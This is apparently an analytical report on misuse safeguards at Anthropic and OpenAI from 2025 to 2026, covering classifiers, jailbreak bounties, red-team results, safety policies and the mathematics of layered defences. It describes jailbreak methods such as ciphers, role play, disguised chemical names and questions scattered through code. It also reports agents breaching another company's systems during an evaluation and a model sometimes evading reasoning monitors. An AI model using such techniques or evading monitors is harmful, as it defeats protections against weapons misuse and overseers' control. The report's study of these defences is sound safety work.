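A public demo from 3 to 10 February challenged people to get a practical version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was a borderline case. These four and others used ciphers, role play and harmless substitutes for the names of chemicals. Almost 14,000 people tried the demo, and the 339 who passed at least one question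 spent roughly 3,700 hours on it between them. Anthropic paid the four who passed all eight a total of $55,000.

Anthropic had made the task easier than real misuse in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which a would-be poisoner could learn only by trying it, and Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers during the week. Even so, somebody found a universal jailbreak in a related system barely a week after the first claim of thousands of hours without one, which shows that such a figure reflects only the attackers who have tried so far.

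### The argument for level 3

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the level 3 protections. Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor at some tasks related to weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring these protections, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that the first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect".

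Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards were good enough. Anthropic's policy required robustness to "persistent attempts" at misuse, which the company took to mean finding the most likely routes by which AI could help someone get a weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that a stricter reader might demand protection against unlikely routes too, or safeguards that never fail, but replied that the policy itself expects jailbreaks and plans for fixing them. This reading is defensible, but it makes the standard hard to fail when a company judges its own safeguards.

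The attacker Anthropic had in mind has a basic scientific education but no expertise in weapons. He needs dozens of answers over weeks or months and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so an occasional jailbreak does him little good. Suppose he needs ten detailed answers and has a 60 per cent chance of getting each one, the figure Anthropic's researchers took from their most successful red teamer. If the steps are independent, his chance of getting all ten at the first attempt is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the steps are no longer independent.

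Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, especially those that leave the model's answers accurate and detailed. It wrote that many such jailbreaks were publicly known and could get around the refusals of most existing models. With level 3, Anthropic aimed to make them rare.

Anthropic estimated that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. This is the closest figure in these documents to a failure rate for the whole defence, and it is not very small. During a 60-day project, an attacker could have a jailbreak on six to twelve days and might save up questions for them. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might get a complete plan in a short time and then carry it out without the model, and it had no confident view on how likely that was. It left such threats out of its main analysis because it thought attackers would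 benefit far more from continuing advice, a judgement on which much of the argument depends.

### What each safeguard adds

The refusal training from level 2 stays in place, and the classifiers are the main new barrier. In tests before release, they blocked 99.7 per cent of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. They also blocked 98.3 per cent of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1 per cent for the older prototype. However, those attackers had targeted a different system, and Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those tested and tuned to block less legitimate use. Its newer bounty and other red teaming revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had found remedies for them.

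*Offline monitoring*, the slower check that Anthropic had planned in 2024, lets the company find attacks that the live filters missed and estimate how often that happens.

Bounties give outsiders a reason to report jailbreaks. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours, the average time the four successful participants in the public demo had taken. Since a criminal might pay more, Anthropic also hired firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks being sold.

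Reports are useful only if developers fix the flaws they reveal, and the evidence for *rapid response* is fairly strong. Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, had a model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on them. Attacks from the later half then succeeded 0.53 per cent of the time, down from 11 per cent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. Over-refusal increased, with false positives on a set of difficult biology questions rising from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic also expected some attacks to need a new kind of defence, which could take months.

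Anthropic can also exempt vetted organisations from particular classifiers, as it had planned, while continuing to monitor them. It manually checks whether they are genuine, how good their security is and whether they have followed its rules. Exemptions leave fewer skilled people with a legitimate reason to look for jailbreaks. But they create another risk, because someone who steals an exempt customer's access key can avoid those classifiers without a jailbreak. The hired firms therefore also look for leaked keys.

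Anthropic's last argument was that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. It gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no training in biology up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had the protected model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model produced significantly better plans than the other two, which did about equally well. This is the right kind of experiment because it measures how much the model helps with a harmful task, not just whether it answers. However, with eight people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming the same of others.

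### What the level 3 claim leaves out

Level 3 concerned only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at first the live classifiers covered only the biological ones. Fraud, harassment, ordinary violence and hacking stayed under the baseline safeguards. Anthropic also excluded non-universal jailbreaks and single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. It admitted that its protection was weaker against anyone who needed only a little help.

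For most kinds of misuse, the documents don't claim that Claude became harder to misuse when Anthropic activated its strongest safeguards, though someone who read about the activation might reasonably have thought that it had become harder to misuse in general.

### A cheaper and less obtrusive filter

By January 2026 Anthropic had found two weaknesses in its first classifiers. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a question through harmless-looking text, such as a computer program, and have the model put them together, or ask for the answer in riddles or code words that the output classifier couldn't interpret. Such attacks make the model less capable, but by varying amounts. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally, 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another, so a developer can't count on a jailbreak to make the answer useless.

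Judging each answer alongside the conversation roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, at 50 per cent more computing cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* then brings the cost down with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that converts the numbers already passing through Claude as it writes into a score for harm. The probe adds almost no computing. It smooths its score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't end a harmless answer. When the score is high, which happened for about 5.5 per cent of traffic, a separate classifier also checks the exchange, and the service decides on

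0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The pair works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that sees the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
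| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody in the programme got answers to all eight questions.

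The reduction in computation is large and convincing. Anthropic's fortyfold figure compares the final design with the computation-heavy one in the second row, but the final design also uses nearly 30 times less computation than the older system. The improvement in security over the third row is much less certain. If the final system were only as secure as that one, the 198,000 attempts made on it would be expected to find about 1.7 serious vulnerabilities, with about an even chance of finding one or none. Experts working outside the bounty programme had also found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, with considerable effort and automated tools.

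With the probe, Anthropic's filter now depends partly on signals inside Claude, so safety hasn't moved entirely out of the model. But Claude's willingness to answer doesn't determine the filter's result.

### A policy with fewer fixed promises

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy the following month. The original had promised a pause if safeguards weren't ready, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, is built around roadmaps of safety goals and "Risk Reports", which Anthropic says quantify the risk across all its deployed models. The table of contents now lists the safety levels in an appendix.

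Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar promises. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development even where the policy didn't require it.

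For misuse, the rewrite suits a company that expects some attacks to succeed, because a risk estimate can account for partial failures better than a pass-or-fail threshold can. The rewrite also gives outsiders less to hold the company to, so the quality of the estimates matters more. A later revision lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors, request external review of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July.

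### One model, two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5. Anthropic lifted some safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through a programme run with the US government. It also planned a version for selected biologists, without the biology and chemistry filters but with the hacking filters still in place.

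When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the service tells the user. The same happens with most requests about biology and chemistry, and with suspected *distillation*, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

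A weaker answer annoys users less than a refusal, which makes it easier for Anthropic to apply its safeguards to a wide range of requests. It reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and admitted that they would catch harmless requests. They cover far more than they did in 2025. Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, partly because it now worried about well-resourced attackers as well as amateurs. It also had separate classifiers for hacking, for which the 2024 policy had set no threshold.

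Anthropic wrote that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It said it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. An outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also published a chart in which Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tasks. Nobody had tried to evade the safeguards in that test, so it shows that the classifiers recognise hacking but not whether they can withstand an attacker.

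To catch attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on models of this class be retained for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Business customers lost some privacy as a result of this safeguard against other people's misuse. Hosting the model also lets Anthropic withdraw it, and the company temporarily suspended access to both versions.

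Anthropic introduced Fable as a model it had "made safe for general use". That claim rested on the combination of the model, the classifiers, the weaker substitute and the list of people allowed to use the model without the classifiers, although its wording resembles the model-level claims of 2023. Mythos is the same model, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous to offer to everyone without the classifiers. The company's own tests had found that Mythos rarely cooperated with misuse, at about the same rate as Opus 4.8, and it expected the same of Fable, but it did not consider this good behaviour enough to release Mythos to the public.

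The arrangement still depends partly on a model, because the fallback is safe only while Opus 4.8 can't do serious harm with the requests it receives. A classifier failure also now exposes more than before, because a user who gets past Fable's filters reaches abilities that Anthropic otherwise reserves for vetted organisations. Anyone who steals a login from one of those organisations reaches the same abilities.

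## OpenAI, Google and xAI since 2025: refusals as one safeguard among several

In February 2025, the month Anthropic published its work on classifiers, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 with a system card whose safety results still followed the 2023 pattern, starting with refusal tests and then covering jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2025). GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers 99 per cent of the time on the standard set of disallowed requests and 85 per cent on a harder set, compared with 83 per cent for GPT-4o and 92 per cent for o1 on the harder set.

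GPT-4.5's jailbreak scores depended heavily on the test. It scored 99 per cent against jailbreaks that OpenAI had collected from human red teamers. On StrongREJECT, an academic test of known attacks, OpenAI counted only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each prompt, and GPT-4.5 stayed safe 34 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for o1. OpenAI accurately said that GPT-4.5 performed close to GPT-4o, but this isn't very reassuring, since GPT-4o had scored only 37 per cent.

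OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 by reusing prompts from attacks on two of its other models instead of having people red-team it directly. GPT-4.5 gave safe responses to 51 per cent of one set and 46 per cent of the other. OpenAI had made both sets deliberately hard, but nobody had designed the prompts to exploit GPT-4.5 in particular, so an attacker who adapted to it might have done better.

Monitoring, classifiers and enforcement appear several pages later, in a list of mitigations that includes no performance figures. As with o1, a medium risk rating meant that OpenAI didn't have to prove these mitigations would work.

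### Preparing for a "High" model

Four months later, OpenAI expected its next models to reach its "High" threshold for helping novices create biological threats. It wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it had "historically" trained models to refuse dangerous requests and would continue to do so when a request was openly harmful. For dual-use subjects such as virology, it would train models to give general explanations without the detail a novice would need.

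OpenAI now listed refusals as the first of five safeguards. The others were monitors that could block an answer, account enforcement, red teaming of the whole service, and security against theft of the model. OpenAI said that people who are good at breaking models usually can't tell whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous, while biologists who can tell usually don't know how to break models. For the most sophisticated red teaming, it put both kinds of expert on the same team.

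Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted an OpenAI official: "We basically need, like, near perfection." He added that human reviewers would have to act quickly on anything automated detection missed. OpenAI published figures the following month that can be roughly compared with this standard.

### The ChatGPT agent's safeguards, in order

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and work with a user's files. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent crossed that threshold, but its earlier models had been "on the cusp", and it worried that a series of small improvements could push a model past it without any one of them looking important.

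OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) still begins with refusal scores. The agent scored between 98.8 and 100 per cent in every category of the standard test. OpenAI wrote that its recent models did so well on this test that it "no longer provides a useful signal", and that the company planned to stop publishing the results. On a newer set of long conversations modelled on real use, the agent scored from 80.3 per cent for threatening harassment to 98.9 per cent for extremism.

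For biology, OpenAI made a separate argument about the whole service. It worked with outside experts to map how someone might acquire, modify and use a known virus. It concluded that an attacker would need the model's help over weeks or months, so the main danger was a user who kept probing. OpenAI then sorted biological content into three categories: help with weapons that has almost no legitimate use, detailed dual-use help with organisms that can reproduce, and general science.

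The first safeguard is *model training*. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests in the weapons category and never to give detailed, usable instructions on dual-use topics. It added that "we do not rely solely on this training for safety".

The next safeguard is a *two-stage monitor* that runs on all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. A fast classifier detects whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the answer into one of the three categories and determines whether the user may see it. Anthropic later adopted the same approach to save compute, using a lightweight check to select what goes to a more compute-intensive one.

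*Account enforcement* deals with users rather than answers. OpenAI uses software and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, to look for people who are trying to make a weapon. It bans them, tries to stop them from returning under other names, and may tell the police in extreme cases.

The last part is *a bounty program and rapid repair*. OpenAI selects researchers to try to get through a series of steps with one jailbreak, hoping to find universal jailbreaks before criminals do. It also watches social media and its own traffic for new attacks. A response team reproduces each attack, checks that the monitor missed it, and updates the monitor or asks for the model to be retrained.

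OpenAI tested the parts separately:

| Safeguard | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Hard prompts from red teamers with relevant doctorates | 87.9% safe answers |
| Model training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe answers |
| Topic classifier | A mix resembling ordinary traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content |
| Reasoning monitor | Earlier misses and borderline cases | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content |
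| Enforcement | Two days of red-team traffic | Staff banned every active red teamer |

OpenAI tuned both stages for high *recall*, which means catching a large share of the relevant material, and accepted false alarms as a tradeoff. On the hard test set, about 35 per cent of what the reasoning monitor flagged was harmless.

### What the figures leave unmeasured

OpenAI gives no failure rate for the service as a whole, and its separate rates for the model and the monitor allow only a rough estimate. The model gave unsafe answers to 12.1 per cent of the hardest prompts. If the two stages of the monitor caught about 80 per cent of those answers (0.96 × 0.838), about 2.4 per cent of the prompts would still produce a harmful answer that reached the user. But OpenAI measured each rate on different material. The true figure could be higher, because a disguise that gets past the model may also get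 past the monitor. It could also be lower, because the monitor's test was unusually hard and included jailbreaks that had worked against an earlier version.

OpenAI's red teaming tested the whole service, although some of the testing used early versions. Sixteen experienced red teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, and 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says that before launch it either fixed each problem or decided after review that the content was allowed. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, or how many hours a successful attack took.

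The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. It had an advantage over ordinary attackers because OpenAI let it read the monitor's reasoning and the text of the policy. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for more tests. The attacks are strong evidence that the early versions could be broken, but weaker evidence about the released product, which might have been much harder to break or might still have been vulnerable to a new attack.

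FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the agent for 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses, each of which let attacks past some of the defences but not all. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably. It also warned that the protection relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

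OpenAI also tested whether the protected agent helped novices. It hired contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology and gave them two one-hour quizzes, one with ordinary internet resources and one with the agent as well. The questions were about anthrax and abrin, a plant poison. With the agent, the average score on abrin rose from 44.7 to 50.5 per cent, while the average on anthrax fell from 37.8 to 36.9 per cent.

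OpenAI had designed this study to detect a large effect (0.6 standard deviations) and found none, but the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The test's length is a bigger problem. OpenAI's own account of the threat involves somebody persisting for weeks or months, and an hour with a new tool is little evidence of what that person could do. Yet OpenAI cites the quizzes as its reason for thinking users can't gradually assemble dangerous help from harmless-looking pieces.

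The enforcement test has a similar weakness. Red teamers repeatedly send the kind of request that reviewers look for. Banning all of them shows that the process catches obvious cases, but not how long a careful attacker could avoid a ban or whether they could return with another account.

OpenAI claims in the card that with these safeguards users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it studied. Later it acknowledges that someone may discover a universal jailbreak after launch. It argues that this risk is low enough because such jailbreaks are hard to find, users who try may be banned, and OpenAI expects to respond quickly. The second statement is much better supported than the first.

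### Two outside readings

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision at launch. He wrote that releasing ChatGPT Agent without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, also reported Barak's view that models no longer provided only information people could find by searching.

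The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published a favourable assessment by Teran, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence of danger and for publishing so much about its tests. She saw the insight that building a weapon takes weeks of help as central to the design, and wrote that OpenAI had focused on patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. This understates how much blocking OpenAI does, since the monitor checks every conversation as it happens. She also raised open questions about how well the system would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller answers, and how quickly it would catch a malicious user.

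AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, was more sceptical. Its review, *ChatGPT Agent*, pointed out that OpenAI's safeguards had become "load-bearing" for the first time. OpenAI could previously argue that its models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous. Now it was saying that a possibly dangerous model was safe because of its safeguards, so a flaw in them would matter much more.

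The reviewer agreed that OpenAI had shown its training and monitor to be moderately robust, but doubted that they would stop a sophisticated user from persistently jailbreaking the system. The reviewer also expected banned users to open new accounts. Because OpenAI had patched the flaws that red teamers found, outsiders couldn't tell how hard it would be to find more.

The sharpest criticism concerned the protection of the model's weights against theft. OpenAI's framework required a High standard of security, but the reviewer found only one "vacuous paragraph" on the subject and couldn't tell whether OpenAI was claiming to meet the standard. The reviewer added that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". That is fair for security, but the claims about jailbreaks are easier to check, because an outsider with an account can at least try to break the service, though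 he risks a ban and can't see how the monitor works.

Despite these complaints, the reviewer rated OpenAI's work on the agent as similar in quality to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than every other AI company's, which would include xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. This one-line judgement covers tests and safeguards together. It suggests that xAI was behind the other three in mid-2025, but it doesn't show whether xAI still based its safety claims on refusal rates. Google DeepMind's framework had used the language of layered safeguards since 2024.

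### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI also kept working on the model's own behaviour. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it replaced much of its refusal training with *safe completions*, a training method that rewards the model for being as helpful as it can without giving a dangerous answer.

Under the earlier policy on illicit behaviour, the model judged whether a prompt asked for advice on wrongdoing, then either answered fully or refused. Yuan and colleagues argue that this was appropriate for early models such as GPT-4 but wasted the abilities of models that can reason. It also rewarded users for hiding their purpose. Under the new policy, the model judges whether its answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, for instance by giving step-by-step guidance or helping to fix a failed attempt. A user who asks how car thieves work, for example, can get a broad overview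 of well-known methods.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. When asked a disguised question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, which o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 withheld the currents and resistances, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

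Under the policy, intent still matters in one case. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model must refuse to give him even general information that it would give anyone else.

To isolate the effect of the new training, Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in that training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, a more realistic but less controlled comparison because those models differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. A reasoning model graded the answers.

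In the controlled comparison, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety on openly malicious ones about the same. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although the extra failures were probably less serious. GPT-5's answers were safer than o3's by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The gains in helpfulness call for some caution. On malicious prompts, the new training raised the score by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. But the rubric gave a bare refusal 1 and a response with safety information 2, so a model that learned to explain its refusals was bound to score higher. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, provide better evidence. They found the new version more helpful in 53 per cent of controlled comparisons and the old one in 30 per cent, and rated the two about equally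 safe.

Yuan and colleagues tested 620 prompts related to biological risk and graded the harmfulness of the unsafe answers. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7 per cent posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. In the controlled biology test, however, the new training improved helpfulness but not the rate of safe answers, so some of GPT-5's overall advantage over o3 probably came from something other than that training.

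Limiting how much each failure gives away is valuable in a layered system, because an attacker then has to get past the monitor more often to collect the same amount of help. The experiments didn't test this directly. They used prompts from ordinary traffic, not from attackers adapting to the new training, and graded each answer separately. A patient user might still combine many permitted overviews into something that OpenAI would have withheld.

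### Releasing a model that OpenAI could not take back

On 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after the agent's launch, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that attackers could fine-tune away the models' refusals and that OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access after release. OpenAI called the document a model card instead of a system card because other people would build the systems that use the models.

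OpenAI therefore argued that even a determined attacker couldn't make gpt-oss dangerous enough to reach the High threshold. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company tried to do so itself. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They worked on the larger model:

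1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while its performance on a general science test held up.
2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

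On one set of long questions about making biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. A refusal test would have given the released model a near-perfect safety score without measuring the model's knowledge.

The fine-tuned model nevertheless did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored one point higher on the fourth. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored below o3 on hacking, and neither model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High in either field.

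OpenAI had also filtered dangerous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but this made little visible difference. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and o4-mini, the two did about as well as each other on biology, even though o4-mini hadn't had the same data cuts. With the refusals removed and the data cuts apparently weak as a safeguard, the case for release depended almost entirely on the limits of the model's abilities.

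This is the right test for an open-weight model, because OpenAI used its own best training methods and few attackers would have the resources to repeat it. But a comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 itself was below the High threshold, and there are reasons to doubt that. In the agent's system card, OpenAI had described its earlier models as close to the threshold. AI Lab Watch points out that o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and complains that OpenAI never explained why this didn't amount to meaningful help for a novice.

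OpenAI had a second argument, which doesn't depend on o3. Other open-weight models already performed nearly as well on most of the biology tests, so withholding gpt-oss would have kept little from an attacker. OpenAI hadn't given those models the same malicious training, so the gap may have been even smaller than the tests showed. But every developer can use this argument in turn. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and warn that a series of small advances in open models could eventually add up to a high or critical level of capability. They also expect even small open models to become that capable if progress continues, and say that releasing such models safely will probably require new methods.

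### Approved users

For hosted models, OpenAI increasingly based what a user could do on who the user was. It had announced its programme for vetted life-science organisations in the agent's system card, where it admitted that the service's safety would depend partly on those organisations' own security.

The same idea spread to hacking, where the dual-use problem is especially awkward because a company looking for holes in its own software needs much the same help as somebody planning to break in. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) describes Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme based on the premise that powerful tools should reach defenders widely, but that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards". The first participants ranged from volunteer security teams to large businesses. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience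 with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a biological counterpart, which offers trusted developers sponsored access to a model called GPT-Rosalind for work such as detecting outbreaks early.

An identity check and a project description give OpenAI some evidence that a prompt alone can't provide about whether somebody is defending a network or attacking it. The programmes also make it easier to be strict with everyone else, because a legitimate researcher who gets blocked can apply to join. As with Anthropic's exemptions, the obvious risk is that an attacker uses a stolen account.

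### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI combined these measures for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

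OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's approach to misuse as layers of refusals, classifiers, and later detection and disruption of threats. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the most advanced features would go only to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It also warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

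The only misuse figure in the announcement is a refusal rate. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, a reduction of 79 per cent, close to the 82 per cent reduction that OpenAI advertised for GPT-4. The new figure is more informative because OpenAI gives the absolute rates for both models and tested them against people's attempts to get round refusals, or at least prompts that imitate them. But it is still an average over prompts that OpenAI chose, and the announcement gives no equivalent figure for the classifiers or the service as a whole.

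OpenAI had achieved much of the improvement by returning to the model itself. It had strengthened the classifiers for GPT-5.6, including some that read signals inside the model, and then invested further in refusals for Astra. It also linked refusals to account monitoring in a new way. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it trained Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as high risk. Two people can send the same prompt and get different answers, depending on how OpenAI's monitoring has assessed their accounts. This gives the model some of the context it otherwise lacks, although a new account would presumably start without a bad record.

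OpenAI also has monitors that can stop Astra itself from taking unauthorised actions. It added them after its agents compromised another company's systems during a hacking evaluation in July, although Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI says the model's own good behaviour is the main protection against such actions and monitoring is an extra layer.

Those monitors partly depend on reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less revealing than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was studying misbehaviour by the model, not by users, but a misuse monitor that relies on the model's reasoning would also have less evidence to work with. FAR.AI had already warned that the agent's protection against misuse relied heavily on monitoring its reasoning.

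## Whether several safeguards stop more misuse than one

Anthropic and OpenAI now describe protection against misuse as a series of safeguards that an attacker has to get past. How much more misuse a series stops than a single safeguard depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same requests. Developers seldom report this overlap, because they often test each safeguard on different material.

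### The arithmetic of three safeguards and a ban

Suppose a service has three safeguards: the model's refusals, a classifier that screens prompts and another that screens answers. Each misses 10 per cent of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 1 in 1,000 harmful requests gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same requests, 1 in 10 gets through, and the developer could switch off any two without making misuse easier. A hundred times as many harmful requests get through in the second case, but the miss rates of the individual safeguards don't show which case applies.

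Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the cases in between. If two safeguards miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same requests, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent. With two safeguards that each miss 10 per cent, the formula comes to 1 per cent plus ρ times 9 per cent. A fairly low correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8 per cent, nearly three times the independent figure but still much better than 10 per cent. A second safeguard is worth something whenever it catches anything that the first one misses.

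Bans also help, by limiting the number of attempts. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt gets through every safeguard, and *d* the chance that a failed attempt gets the user banned. On each attempt, he either gets his answer (probability *s*), fails and loses his account (probability (1 − *s*)*d*), or fails and can try again. If he keeps trying until he gets the answer or a ban, his chance of getting the answer is

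*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success (*s* = 0.001) and a 10 per cent chance of getting the user banned (*d* = 0.1), he has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding before he is banned, because he gets only about ten attempts on average. He would have a 63 per cent chance if he could make 1,000 attempts without being banned. Using ten accounts one after another raises his chance from about 1 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

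| Case | Attempt gets through | Failed attempt brings a ban | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safeguards | 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Independent safeguards, weak monitoring | 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 61% |
| Safeguards that all fail together | 10% | 10% | 53% | Over 99% |

Bans do much less good in the last case, because the user will probably get his answer before he loses his first account.

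These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, that the user learns nothing from failed attempts, that the developer doesn't recognise a returning user, and that the user needs only one answer. A published jailbreak breaks the first assumption, since somebody who copies it may succeed at once. The last assumption can make the safeguards look worse than they are, because a project that needs dozens of answers gives the developer more chances to catch the user. A universal jailbreak would remove much of that advantage.

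The formula also treats *s* and *d* as separate quantities, but a disguise that gets past the classifiers may also get past the monitoring. A skilled attacker could therefore have a higher *s* and a lower *d* than other attackers.

### Testing for shared failures

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the overlap on a small scale. They added seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with weak refusals, and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. One safeguard was a separate classifier that read both prompts and answers. The others included a filter for unnatural text, two probes that read the model's internal signals, and an added instruction that encouraged refusal. An automated attack used knowledge of each safeguard to search for prompts that would get past it. They ran the whole search three times.

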